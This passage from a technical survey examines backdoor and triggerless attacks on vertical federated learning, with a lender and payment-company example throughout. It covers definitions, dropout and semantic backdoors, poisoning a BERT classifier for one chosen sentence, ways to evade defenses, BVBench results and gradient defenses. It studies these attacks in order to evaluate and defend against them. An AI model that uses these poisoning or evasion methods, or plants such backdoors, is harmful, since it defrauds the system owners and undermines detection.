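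Replay copies individual records, whereas the 2026 triggerless attack averages a whole cluster, which should make it less dependent on any one person's data. It also adds fresh noise to every false embedding, whereas Qiu and colleagues used random noise only as a fixed pattern to plant during training. The class centre and the scaling, however, were not new to VFL attacks. Liu and colleagues themselves credit both to He and colleagues' trigger-based attack, BASL, which is called BackSplitVFL in this report.

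Qiu and colleagues had also tested amplification without a trigger, as a baseline they called the scale attack. They multiplied the embedding of a random target-class record by a factor such as 10 and sent the result to an honestly trained model. The attack worked when the attacker held more than half the features, and it did better than replay on tasks with many classes. The 2026 paper goes further by measuring how success changes with the factor, relating the factor to the number of honest parties, and testing the attack with up to 32 passive parties.

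The triggerless attack's remaining advantage is that it doesn't need output probabilities. The surrogate version from 2022 didn't need them either, but it poisoned training and used 500 labelled pictures on CIFAR-10, whereas the triggerless attack needs ten and doesn't tamper with training. This combination is a real improvement on the main attacks of Qiu and colleagues, and it makes the attack much more plausible for a company that never sees the lender's predictions. It had precedents, though. The scale attack needs only one record that the attacker knows to be in the target class, and in 2025 He and Chang tested both Replace and the altered LR-BA after honest training and without output probabilities.

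Liu and colleagues could defend their claim to be first by pointing out that they wrote about backdoors, while Pang and colleagues present dominating inputs as an extension of adversarial examples, and Qiu and colleagues list their method separately from backdoor attacks. The claim would then depend on whether sending a false embedding to an honestly trained model counts as a backdoor.

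## Whether an attack without a trigger is still a backdoor

The word "backdoor" usually implies three things: the attacker planted something in the model during training, a particular pattern activates it, and the attacker can use it at will. The triggerless attacker plants nothing and needs no particular pattern, but it can still try to force a prediction whenever it likes. In the table, "at will" means that the attacker chooses when to try, even if some attempts fail.

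| Attack | Planted in training | Needs a particular pattern | Available at will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient replacement, VILLAIN, BadVFL, BadVFL*, BackSplitVFL, LFBA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HASSLE | Yes | Yes, one learned embedding | Yes |
| Triggerless attack with a raised learning rate | Yes, extra influence | No | Yes |
| Adversarial dominating inputs | No | No, many inputs work | Yes, after a search |
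| Replay | No | No, many stored embeddings work | Yes |
| Triggerless attack, honest version | No | No, the noise changes each time | Yes |

### The case for the name

Liu and colleagues give their attacker the same goal as one who uses a trigger, which is to have the model predict correctly from honest embeddings and output the target label from false ones. On this functional view, a backdoor is any hidden way to control a model that otherwise works normally. If the payment company gets a bad loan approved, the lender loses the same amount whether or not the attack used a trigger.

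Zhao and colleagues define a VFL backdoor as an association that the attacker implants by manipulating training. But the backdoor attacks listed in their benchmark include a version of HijackVFL that uses output probabilities and no labelled records. This appears to be the attack that Qiu and colleagues ran after honest training, which would not meet the benchmark's own definition.

The functional view is too broad. An adversarial example also leaves a model's ordinary behaviour intact and can make it output a chosen class on demand, yet researchers normally distinguish such examples from backdoors. On this view, even the earlier toy system, which only adds one number from each company, would contain a backdoor.

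The attack is more like submitting a forged payslip. With an amplification factor of 1, the false embedding describes a reliable payer, and the top model correctly treats it as evidence of repayment. The embedding is false only because it describes someone else. With a larger factor, the company also exploits the lack of a limit on embedding size.

### The case against

Most definitions of a backdoor attack require the attacker to plant something. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) defines backdoor attacks as training-time attacks that insert hidden functionality into a model. *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2020) likewise distinguishes backdoors from adversarial examples by their interference with training. Liu and colleagues' background section defines a backdoor attack as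 one that causes wrong predictions by implanting triggers, a definition their own attack does not meet.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) offers a more precise test based on a classifier's decision boundaries, the borders between the regions of inputs it assigns to different classes. Backdoor attacks move these boundaries, while adversarial examples exploit them where they already are. Liu and colleagues write that their attack leaves the boundaries "identical to those from benign training", so by this test it is an adversarial attack.

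There is also a formal definition from cryptography, which *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) credits to Goldwasser and colleagues. An honest procedure, Train, produces a clean model. A second procedure, Backdoor, produces a tampered model and a secret key. A third, Activate, uses the key to turn an input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ that changes the tampered model's answer, where "nearby" means

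$$\lVert x - x' \rVert < \epsilon.$$

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish models made by Backdoor from models made by Train. In the triggerless attack, Backdoor and Train are the same procedure, so the attack is trivially undetectable. But it fails the closeness condition. In the earlier example, the false embedding is about 12 units from the true one, whereas VILLAIN's pattern would have moved it about 1.1. Closeness matters less in VFL than with pictures because nobody looks at an embedding, but the lender can still measure its length.

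*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) distinguishes planted backdoors from natural adversarial examples for several reasons. A malicious trainer can plant a backdoor even if honest training would produce a model with no adversarial examples. Only someone with the key can use the backdoor, while anyone might exploit a natural weakness. The backdoor also needs a much smaller change to the input, roughly $d^{\epsilon}$ for an input of $d$ numbers and some small $\epsilon$, compared with $\sqrt{d}$ for a natural adversarial example. For 10,000 numbers and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is about 2.5 compared with 100.

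By these criteria, too, the triggerless attack seems to exploit a natural weakness. Any passive party with informative features could do the same through its own embedding, and the attack would fail if no single party's embedding could change the top model's prediction.

The case against calling the attack a backdoor is weaker for variants in which the attacker doesn't train honestly. For example, a payment company that secretly raises its learning rate during training gains extra influence over the finished model, even though it hasn't taught the model a pattern.

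### What the lender could detect

Suppose the lender buys a scanner that inspects finished models for backdoors. If the payment company trained honestly, its later intentions make no difference to the model, so

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{future attacker}) = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{honest partner}).$$

A scanner that wrongly flags 5% of clean models will also flag 5% of models attacked without a trigger, however well it detects real triggers. Searching the training embeddings for poisoned records and retraining the top model to erase a planted association also fail, because the attack creates neither.

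A lender that thinks of the attack as false data could instead check embeddings as they arrive, or limit how much one company can change a prediction. It could also require proof that an embedding came from the agreed bottom model, but the proof would have to cover the applicant's features as well, because a company could run that model on falsified features.

Defenses during training could still help if they don't depend on finding something planted. For example, the lender could make labels harder to infer, or train the top model to rely less on any one company.

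### Planted backdoors without an input pattern

Outside VFL, "triggerless" already described attacks that plant a hidden behavior in the model. Salem and colleagues used dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training so that a network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Their attacker controls the training and picks one or more target neurons. In some batches, the attacker switches off exactly those neurons and replaces the true labels with a target label. The model learns to give that label whenever those neurons are off.

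The attacker then leaves dropout running at prediction time, at a very low rate. Any ordinary input can now activate the backdoor, provided that the right neurons happen to drop out. With $N$ target neurons in one layer and a dropout rate $R$, the ideal chance per query is $R^N$, so the chance of at least one activation in $q$ independent queries is

$$1 - (1 - R^N)^q.$$

With one target neuron and a rate of 0.1%, this gives about 39% for 500 queries, 78% for 1,500 and 92% for 2,500. On CIFAR-10, Salem and colleagues measured about 46%, 80% and 92%. Their headline success rate of almost 100% is for 5,000 queries per input, with a single hit counted as a success. To activate the backdoor at will, the attacker must also set the model's random seed and keep count of the queries.

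The formula underestimates the attack's success rate when there are many target neurons. For 50 neurons and a dropout rate of 10%, it gives a chance of $10^{-50}$ per query, but the attack succeeded about 15% of the time within 5,000 queries on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Those successes can't have come from all 50 neurons dropping out together. Dropping out only some of them may have been enough, or dropout may have caused ordinary errors that happened to produce the target label.

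#### Semantic backdoors

The semantic backdoors of Bagdasaryan and colleagues use a feature of the scene instead of an added pattern. They simulated horizontal federated learning with 100 participants on CIFAR-10. The attacker labelled green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall as birds. It trained a model on these images and multiplied its update by 100 so that averaging with the honest updates would not cancel it out.

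One malicious update raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, and the rate then gradually declined. But the test pictures were 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs per feature, so the result is weak evidence about green cars in general.

A semantic backdoor works on inputs that nobody has altered. In one example, an attacker wants cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. Once the backdoor is in the model, every car that uses the model could make the mistake without further action by the attacker. But the attacker has less control over when the backdoor activates, unless it chooses a feature that only it can supply, such as a special hat. The unusual bill amount described earlier would be a semantic backdoor in the lender's system.

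*XMAM* (2022), which studies defenses for horizontal federated learning, also lists edge-case backdoors. In these, the attacker gives wrong labels to inputs that rarely occur in the participants' data, so the inputs' rarity serves in place of a trigger.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues preferred semantic backdoors because a pixel-pattern backdoor requires the attacker to poison training and then alter the input as well. An attacker who can alter the input could use an adversarial example and skip the poisoning, so they call pixel-pattern backdoors "strictly weaker" than adversarial attacks. That claim is too strong, because a planted pattern can work with a smaller change and spares the attacker the search for an adversarial example. But their basic point anticipates the triggerless attack, and Liu and colleagues made it about embeddings eight years later.

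#### Poisoning for one chosen sentence

Gan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, replaced the pattern with closeness to one sentence. Their attacker chooses the sentence it wants the model to misclassify before training. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the 300 training sentences that have the target label and are closest to the chosen sentence in the feature space of BERT, a language model.
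2. It swaps words for synonyms to bring these sentences closer still, while keeping them fluent and close to their original meaning.
3. It adds the best results to the training data with their correct labels.

The trained model then tends to give the chosen sentence the same label as its new neighbours. On film reviews, the attack succeeded 98.0% of the time with the smaller BERT model, and about 40 poisoned sentences were enough for a success rate of nearly 100%. Human checkers agreed with the labels of all the poisoned reviews.

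This success rate is the share of 300 attacks that succeeded, whereas a trigger has to work on many inputs to the same model. The set-up also favoured the attacker. Gan and colleagues froze BERT during the poisoned training, so the distances the attacker had measured did not change.

Gan and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the attack for a single target example. An attacker could not use it on a loan applicant they had not chosen before training. The method closely resembles feature collision, a form of data poisoning that places correctly labelled examples near a target. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes clean-label backdoors as conceptually similar to feature collision, but these backdoors still have a trigger that the attacker can add to new inputs. Gan and colleagues suggest altering other sentences so that they are close to the original target, which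 would make their attack more like a conventional backdoor.

#### When the original pattern stops working

Even a backdoor planted with a trigger may not depend on that exact pattern. Abad and colleagues averaged a model's internal features over clean pictures and over the same pictures with the trigger, and took the difference between the two averages as the "backdoor direction". They searched for other small changes to a picture that moved its features in this direction and produced the target class. After defenses had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance, these alternative triggers still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

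Showing that these changes use the planted backdoor is harder. Abad and colleagues found that a standard adversarial search, which ignores the backdoor direction, could be about as successful. As evidence that the search still uses the backdoor, they point to how closely its changes align with that direction. But they also define the "backdoor region" as all features that the model assigns to the target class, and a clean model has such a region too. Running the same search on a clean model would be the natural comparison. In the lender's system, the class centre for "repaid" would normally fall in such a region even if no one had planted a backdoor.

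### Planted and natural features

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data. Many defenses look for poisoned examples as outliers, an approach borrowed from robust statistics. That field can give guarantees because it makes assumptions about how clean data is distributed, such as that it roughly follows a bell curve, but no comparable description exists for photographs.

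They support this with two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In the first, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats without changing the labels. A model trained on these pictures was more likely to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. Every poisoned example was a plausible picture with a correct label, so it is unclear why a detector should flag it. In the second, they changed no training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could still make the model classify it as "tennis ball", because of how that class looks in ImageNet.

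They call the tennis ball a "natural backdoor" and say that it would count as a backdoor attack by most definitions. Their formal definition allows this, perhaps by accident, because it lets the attacker change at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the training set, which includes changing nothing. On this reading, the triggerless attack would also qualify. Yet they later assume that a model trained without poisoned examples does poorly on inputs with the trigger, since otherwise they would consider the model "already compromised". That assumption rules out both the tennis ball and the triggerless attack.

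Khaddaj and colleagues then show how attackers can get around existing defenses by violating their assumptions. Some defenses assume that poisoned examples form a separate group in the model's features, but an attacker can design examples that don't. Some assume that the trigger is small, but it can be something larger, such as a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones, but correctly labelled poisoned examples can.

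Their alternative is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with a feature when the training set contains $k$ such examples. The strength of the feature is

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k),$$

or how much one more example changes the result. One more picture of a rare dog breed helps a model considerably with that breed, while one more picture with sky in it changes little.

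To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each setting. In a typical setting, with 1.5% of the pictures poisoned, the model classified 19.9% of triggered pictures correctly. After they removed the most suspicious tenth of the training data and retrained, that figure rose to 85.1%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by only 1.6 points. An existing defense did slightly better in six of the eight settings, but their defense did 13 points better in one of the other two.

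The assumption initially failed in one setting with 5% poisoning, where adding more poisoned examples no longer changed the model's output. Training on smaller random subsets solved this, but a real defender might not know this was necessary.

Their argument convincingly shows a limit on what anyone can learn from the data alone. But planted and natural features still have different histories, so a lender with reliable records of who changed which picture could tell the hats from the tennis ball.

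#### Other work on the distinction

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved a similar conclusion in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. No method can detect every backdoor without knowing something about the attacker, except when the data can take very few values. They stress that detection can still work in specific cases.

An earlier method, *EX-RAY* (2021), relies on one such assumption. It treats a suspected trigger as natural if it mainly contains features of the target class, and as planted if it shares few of them. The hats would probably look planted by this standard, but the class centre for "repaid" would look natural because it comes from the embeddings of people, most of whom repaid.

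*Securing Code Understanding* (2026) extends the concept of natural backdoors to models that analyse computer code. It traces them to accidental correlations in unpoisoned training data and distinguishes them from universal adversarial perturbations, which need not correspond to anything meaningful. The triggerless attack does not fit either description well. The lender wants the model to learn the link between paying bills on time and repaying a loan, but at a high amplification factor the embedding no longer resembles any real customer's.

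Recent work in cryptography studies planted backdoors. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) defines undetectability as a game in which an efficient algorithm is given all of a model's parameters and must distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. The result depends on which clean models are used for comparison. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors installed by poisoning generally cannot have this kind of undetectability. In one of its results, the defender reruns the attacker's procedure. The argument depends on assumptions about the defender's capacity and what it can observe, and it does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker optimises against a secret key. Neither result changes whether the triggerless attack counts as a backdoor, because the model in that attack is clean.

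### What to call these attacks

In VFL, when the attacker trains honestly, the triggerless attack is better described as sending false data at prediction time. Liu and colleagues' claim to be first fails under either definition of a backdoor. If a backdoor must be planted, their attack isn't one, and if control on demand is enough, dominating inputs and the replay attack were already triggerless backdoors in 2022. Their practical warning still holds, because a lender that looks only for planted triggers will miss the attack.

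A weakness in an ordinary model can reasonably be called a backdoor without a trigger if someone planted it. The dropout attack and semantic backdoors qualify, while the attack on a single sentence is closer to targeted data poisoning. A natural weakness such as the tennis ball is not a backdoor, since nobody put it there. But someone who downloads a model without knowing its history may be unable to tell a planted weakness from a natural one, and would need protection from both.

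## How success is measured, and what happens on realistic data

Papers on these attacks all report an attack success rate (ASR), but they don't all calculate it over the same records. Which records are counted makes a large difference to the ASR when the attacker infers labels badly, because the attacker then alters some records by mistake and misses others it wanted to alter.

### One attack, several success rates

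Suppose the payment company attacks a batch of 100 applicants, 20 of whom would default. It wants to get defaulters approved, so it falsifies only the embeddings of applicants it believes would default. It picks 25 people, 15 of whom would default.

| Applicants | Number | Embedding sent | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulters the company recognised | 15 | False | 9 |
| Defaulters it missed | 5 | True | 1 |
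| Good borrowers it took for defaulters | 10 | False | 10 |
| Other good borrowers | 70 | True | 68 |

Liu and colleagues define three rates that apply here. The manipulated success rate (mASR) covers every altered record, so it is 19 out of 25, or 76%. The real success rate (rASR) covers only altered records that truly belong to the source class, so it is 9 out of 15, or 60%. The label inference success rate is the share of labels the company inferred correctly, which is 85% here.

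The lender approved 9 of the 20 defaulters (45%) on false embeddings, but none of these rates measures that share. The manipulated rate makes the attack look most successful because it includes ten good borrowers whom the lender would probably have approved anyway. The rates also don't subtract mistakes the model would have made without an attack. If the model would have approved three of the 15 recognised defaulters on their true embeddings, and these three are among the nine, the attack changed only six decisions.

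The scores given earlier for the triggerless attack are manipulated rates for attacks on any record and real rates for attacks on one source class. The two sets of scores can therefore differ because of how success was measured as well as because of the attack itself.

For attacks that use a trigger, Liu and colleagues add three "backdoor implantation rates", which they measure on training records. The first is the share of all target-class records that the model classifies correctly. The second is the share of records with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. The third is the same share, counting only records with the trigger that truly belong to the target class.

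These rates can look good even if the model has learned nothing from the trigger. Say the payment company puts its pattern on 20 borrowers it believes repaid, and 15 of them did. A model that ignores the pattern and classifies every borrower correctly from the other companies' data scores 75% on the second rate and 100% on the third. VILLAIN's rates on MNIST with four passive parties were almost the same, at 75.21% and 99.50%.

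### BVBench

In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues released BVBench, a benchmark that runs nine attacks in the same system. Earlier researchers had tested their attacks in their own systems, which had top models of one to four layers and different bottom models and optimizers (the procedures that turn gradients into parameter changes). More than half of the papers had no official code, so Zhao and colleagues had to rebuild several attacks. When a rebuilt attack did not reach its published scores, they contacted the original researchers.

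Six of the nine are trigger-based attacks described earlier: VILLAIN, BadVFL, BadVFL*, BackSplitVFL, LFBA and HijackVFL. HijackVFL is the benchmark's name for the attacks of Qiu and colleagues, some versions of which need no trigger. The other three date from 2025. Chen, Chen and colleagues designed BAEVFL for systems that encrypt their messages, and Liu, Lyu and colleagues designed LMP and PMP, which manipulate embeddings.

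Every model in BVBench trains for 50 passes through the data with the same optimizer and a learning rate of 0.001, and the top model always has two layers. The benchmark includes CIFAR-10 as a reference, with two parties each holding part of every image. In the other five datasets, the features are divided according to how the data arose.

| Dataset | Data | Parties | Classes | Records | MTA without attack |
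|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Images | 16 | 4 | 3,927 | 66.76 |
| KUHAR | Tables | 2 | 18 | 20,750 | 62.93 |
| PTB-XL | Medical signals and tables | 3 | 5 | 16,244 | 43.93 |
| Vehicle | Tables | 2 | 3 | 78,823 | 83.45 |
| NUS-WIDE | Tables | 5 | 2 | 269,648 | 78.42 |

There are only five datasets, and none concerns lending. *VertiBench* (2023), an earlier benchmark for VFL, says that privacy concerns discourage companies from publishing such data. It names NUS-WIDE and Vehicle among the few real datasets and warns that the existing ones may not represent the range of possible systems. *MARS-VFL*, the source of KUHAR and PTB-XL, also attributes the shortage of public data to privacy.

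Testing every attack under the same set-up can still favour some over others. Zhao and colleagues kept each attack's published settings where they could. If a paper gave different settings for different datasets, they used its CIFAR-10 settings throughout, and they also tuned any missing settings on CIFAR-10. A poor score on KUHAR may therefore mean that the attack needed different settings for that dataset. However, a real attacker would have little chance to test settings before joint training began.

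### BVBench's formulas

Zhao and colleagues average over classes so that the largest class does not dominate. Let $C$ be the number of classes, $D_c$ the test records that truly belong to class $c$, $t$ the target class, and $F(\tilde{x})$ the model's prediction for record $x$ after the manipulation. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x\in D_c}\mathbf{1}\big[F(\tilde{x})=t\big].$$

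The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The formula finds the share of each class that ends up in the target class, then averages these shares with equal weight.

Main task accuracy (MTA) is the macro-averaged F1 score described earlier for label inference, measured on untouched test records:

$$\mathrm{MTA} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\mathrm{F1}_c.$$

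So MTA in BVBench is not the plain percentage of correct predictions that other papers call by that name.

### The score of an attack that changes nothing

The sum in the ASR formula includes the target class. Records that already belong to that class count as successes when the model classifies them correctly, so an attack with no effect still gets a positive score.

A lender's model might predict repayment for 95% of good borrowers and 40% of defaulters. If the attacker's manipulation has no effect, the ASR is (95 + 40) / 2 = 67.5% when the target is "will repay" and (5 + 60) / 2 = 32.5% when the target is "will default". The average over the two targets is 50%.

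This average does not depend on how good the model is. Let $r_{c,t}$ be the share of class $c$ that the model assigns to class $t$ when the manipulation changes nothing. Each record receives exactly one prediction, so the shares for a class add up to 1 over all values of $t$. BVBench's main results average the ASR over all target classes, which gives

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{t=1}^{C}\mathrm{ASR}_t = \frac{1}{C^2}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{t=1}^{C} r_{c,t} = \frac{1}{C^2}\cdot C = \frac{1}{C}.$$

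An attack that has no effect therefore scores 50% on two-class NUS-WIDE, 33.33% on three-class Vehicle and 5.56% on 18-class KUHAR. BAEVFL scored exactly the same as an attack with no effect on both Vehicle and KUHAR.

BAEVFL could have changed predictions and still produced these matches. The derivation only requires that altered records get the same predictions whichever class the attacker targets. If a trigger sent every record to one fixed class, the attack would score 100% when that class was the target and 0% otherwise, which also averages to $1/C$. BAEVFL did affect the model on KUHAR, where it reduced MTA from 62.93 to 38.15. It evidently disrupted training without giving the attacker control over the result.

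An attack can also score below $1/C$ if its manipulation drives records away from the target class. VILLAIN scored 0.04% on KUHAR, and BadVFL scored 7.92% on Satellite, where an attack without effect would score 25%. The wrong labels described earlier probably explain these scores. They can teach the top model to treat the trigger as evidence against the target class, so at prediction time the trigger pushes even true members of that class out of it. VILLAIN also reduced MTA on KUHAR to 12.43, and a lender would be unlikely to use a model with such low accuracy.

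#### Other papers have a different zero point

The $1/C$ rule does not apply to the triggerless paper, because Liu and colleagues most likely left out test images that already belong to the target class. These make up about a tenth of the MNIST test images, so counting them as failures would have limited the success rate to about 90%, but the paper's attack on any record reached 100% with a single passive party. They probably did not count as successes either, since VILLAIN scored 0.00% on CINIC-10. With these images left out, an attack with no effect would score only the rate at which the model already mistakes other images for the target class. On CIFAR-10, where the model got about 35% of images wrong, that rate would be about 4% if the mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes.

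Qiu and colleagues' formula for the success rate divides by the whole test set, but their experiments must have counted only the source class. They report a success rate of 0.01% for turning horses into cars, which would be impossible if real cars classified as cars also counted as successes.

VILLAIN's two failures on CIFAR-10 are therefore similar but not identical. Its 9.99% in BVBench is almost exactly the no-effect score of 10%, while its 7.85% with four passive parties in the triggerless paper is somewhat above the no-effect score for that setup.

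### Results on naturally divided data

The table shows ASR for four of the nine attacks, next to the score of an attack that changes nothing.

| Dataset | No effect | BackSplitVFL | HijackVFL | BAEVFL | VILLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.00% | 88.04% | 64.12% | 68.11% | 9.99% |
| Satellite | 25.00% | 100.00% | 38.93% | 27.52% | 15.10% |
| KUHAR | 5.56% | 72.11% | 7.82% | 5.56% | 0.04% |
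| PTB-XL | 20.00% | 98.84% | 28.75% | 27.85% | 26.34% |
| Vehicle | 33.33% | 87.61% | 89.56% | 33.33% | 40.87% |
| NUS-WIDE | 50.00% | 82.04% | 96.30% | 69.95% | 55.27% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that VFL backdoors are considerably less effective than earlier papers implied. No attack met their standard on every dataset, though BackSplitVFL came close, scoring between 72% and 100%. BadVFL* ranged from 6.76% on KUHAR to 99.15% on NUS-WIDE. On CIFAR-10, VILLAIN lowered MTA by about five points and the other eight attacks barely changed it, but several attacks lowered it severely on the natural datasets. BackSplitVFL scored 100% on Satellite, but MTA fell from 66.76 to 57.24.

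The conclusion is less reassuring for a lender than it sounds, because loan approval has two classes and uses tabular data, and the attacks did best on the two datasets most similar in these respects. Six of the nine attacks scored above 87% on Vehicle, and five scored above 94% on NUS-WIDE, well above the no-effect levels. Most of the failures were on datasets with four or more classes.

#### Which version of HijackVFL ran

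Of the attacks in BVBench, HijackVFL is the most similar to the triggerless attack. Qiu and colleagues described three versions of it, and only one uses honest training. BVBench lists all three in its overview but gives results for just one, without saying which. If those results are for the version with honest training, they are the best available evidence about attacks that follow honest training.

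Zhao and colleagues write that their software gives each party only the information that fits its role. That should exclude output probabilities, which would leave only the surrogate version of the attack, which poisons training.

The second clue is the drop in MTA on Satellite, from 66.76 without an attack to 54.25 with HijackVFL. Honest training should have left MTA unchanged apart from random variation, although that variation may be large on a dataset of under 4,000 records. On the other five datasets, MTA fell by less than two points or rose slightly. The scores seem most likely to come from the poisoning version with a surrogate, so they are probably weak evidence of what an attacker can do after honest training.

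#### Why the scores differ so much between datasets

The number of parties does not explain HijackVFL's results. The attack did best on NUS-WIDE, with five parties, and scored close to no effect on KUHAR, with two. Qiu and colleagues had suggested that tabular data are easier to attack than pictures because the split leaves each attribute whole, whereas half a picture may show only half an object. This explanation fits the results on Vehicle and NUS-WIDE but not on KUHAR, which is also tabular.

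They also suggested that a model that often misclassifies genuine data will often misclassify a false embedding too, which fits the BVBench results better. They based this on a dataset of facial expressions, where the model was only about 60% accurate and their attack reached 99% only when the attacker held 90% of the features. In BVBench, HijackVFL likewise did well on the two natural datasets with the highest MTA and poorly on the three with the lowest. Five datasets are too few to separate the effect of accuracy from that of the number of classes, because models also tend to be less accurate when there are more classes.

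BackSplitVFL did not follow this pattern, scoring 98.84% on PTB-XL, where the model was worst. An attacker who plants a strong pattern can create a new link to the target class, but one who imitates the class depends on links the model has already learned. The triggerless attack also imitates the class, so one would expect weak models to limit it too.

### The majority class

Averages over target classes hide large differences. Zhao and colleagues repeated the attacks on Satellite with each of the four classes as the target, and almost all the attacks did best when the target was the largest class.

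Part of this advantage may exist before any attack. An attack with no effect scores $1/C$ on average across targets, but it scores higher when the target is a class that the model predicts too often. In the lending example, such an attack scored 67.5% with "will repay" as the target and 32.5% with "will default". To measure the attack's own contribution, one would have to subtract the score for the same target on untouched records.

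The bias became stronger when an attacker planted triggers for all classes at once. The attacker had no more labelled records in total than before and had to spread them over the classes. BackSplitVFL succeeded 100% of the time for the largest class and failed completely for the other three. This is a problem for the attacker described earlier who does not know what the classes mean and gives each cluster its own trigger.

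The payment company has an easier task because the class it wants is normally the largest, so an average over both targets would understate its chances. A company that wanted to get good applicants refused, perhaps to harm a competitor's customers, would be working against the bias toward that class. Qiu and colleagues removed this bias from their bankruptcy and advertising data by duplicating records until the classes were equally large, so their results do not show how it would affect a lender.

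### Chance, other parties and collusion

The success rate of some attacks also depends on when training stops. With one target on the Vehicle dataset, BAEVFL's success rate fell from 100% to 0% between one pass through the data and the next, then was back at 100% two passes later. Changing the random seed also changed the results.

An attack with no effect could not score 0% there, because the model would still classify many true members of the target class correctly. The swings are more consistent with a trigger that sends nearly every record to one class, which changes from one pass to the next. This would also explain why BAEVFL averages exactly 33.33% on Vehicle. Whatever the cause, a paper that reported only the final model could have presented BAEVFL as either perfect or useless, depending on when training stopped. The attacker does not decide when training ends, so it could not count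 on the attack working in the final model.

On Satellite, Zhao and colleagues varied the number of parties from two to 16, so the attacker's share of the top model's input ranged from 50% down to 6.25%. Success depended strongly on the number of parties. Attacks that altered embeddings consistently did better than those that altered features, which fits the earlier point that the bottom model may weaken a pattern in the features. This somewhat favours the triggerless attack, which replaces the embedding directly.

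They tested collusion on NUS-WIDE with two attackers among the five parties. Two attackers with the same target did substantially better than one, while two with different targets interfered with each other and did worse. Liu and colleagues did not test collusion in triggerless attacks, but their amplification rule suggests it would help. If two of four passive parties collude, the ratio $\eta_0$ falls from 3 to 1, and each colluder can send a much smaller embedding.

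### The triggerless attack has not had this test

BVBench's nine attacks do not include the triggerless attack of February 2026, and no one seems to have since published a test of it on naturally divided features. Its reported success rates of 85% to 94%, for image data and four passive parties, all come from artificial splits.

The way Liu and colleagues divided the pictures probably helped. They assigned columns to the parties at random. These were presumably columns of pixels, because the numbers of parties they tried all divide evenly into the width of the picture, 28 pixels for MNIST and 32 for CINIC-10. With four parties, each would hold seven columns scattered over an MNIST digit, so all four would have roughly equal information about it. That suits the amplification rule, which assumes equally influential parties.

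BVBench's scores for similar attacks cannot replace the missing results. BackSplitVFL also uses a scaled class centre, but it plants its pattern during training, and the version of HijackVFL that BVBench tested probably did some planting too. The two attacks' scores also differ widely on the datasets with many classes, with 72.11% against 7.82% on KUHAR.

Testing the triggerless attack on BVBench would take little extra compute. Because the attacker trains honestly, a researcher could use the unattacked models that BVBench already trains for comparison, without retraining them for each target class. Results on Vehicle and NUS-WIDE would show whether the attack works on tabular data with few classes. Results on Satellite would show whether amplification can overcome 15 honest parties whose features were not assigned at random.

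## Defenses that act during training

During training, the lender can try to stop an attacker from inferring labels or planting a trigger. Zhao and colleagues note that the active party, here the lender, can inspect, store and change every embedding it receives during training and every gradient it returns. But a triggerless attacker only needs embeddings that reflect the labels, and the lender needs those too to predict well.

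### Clipping, compressing and adding noise to gradients

Returned gradients contain information about labels, so several defenses alter them before the lender sends them. Suppose the true gradient for one embedding is (3, 0.2, −4, −0.1), which has a length of about 5.

| Defense | What the lender does | What the company receives |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Shortens any gradient longer than a limit, here 1 | (0.6, 0.04, −0.8, −0.02) |
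| Compression | Keeps only the largest elements, here half of them | (3, 0, −4, 0) |
| Noise | Adds random numbers, here with a standard deviation of 1 | (2.4, 1.1, −4.3, −0.9) |

With a limit of $C$, clipping replaces the gradient $g$ with

$$g' = g \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g \rVert}\right).$$

A low limit on gradient length removes differences in length but keeps each gradient's direction. In an earlier example, a defaulter's gradient was nine times as long as that of a borrower who repaid. The limit would hide that clue, but the two gradients would still point in opposite directions.

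Differential privacy turns noise into a formal guarantee. In its simplest form, it requires that for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes $S$, the training procedure $M$ satisfies

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S].$$

A smaller privacy budget $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection and more noise. One record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but up to about twentyfold at $\varepsilon = 3$.

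These changes make it harder for an attacker to put a trigger on the right records. Lee and colleagues found that the rival attacks they tested, which compare the server's gradients, inferred labels poorly under noise. Altered gradients may also weaken a trigger in the features, because the bottom model has to learn to pass the trigger on. Altered gradients do less against a pattern in the embedding. The lender updates the top model with its own gradients, so if it alters only the gradients it returns, the top model still learns the pattern.

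It is also hard to choose how much noise to add. Zhao and colleagues point out that gradients differ in size between datasets, so the same noise may have no effect on one and ruin training on another. In *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (2021), more noise or heavier compression made a backdoor less successful but significantly reduced accuracy on the main task.

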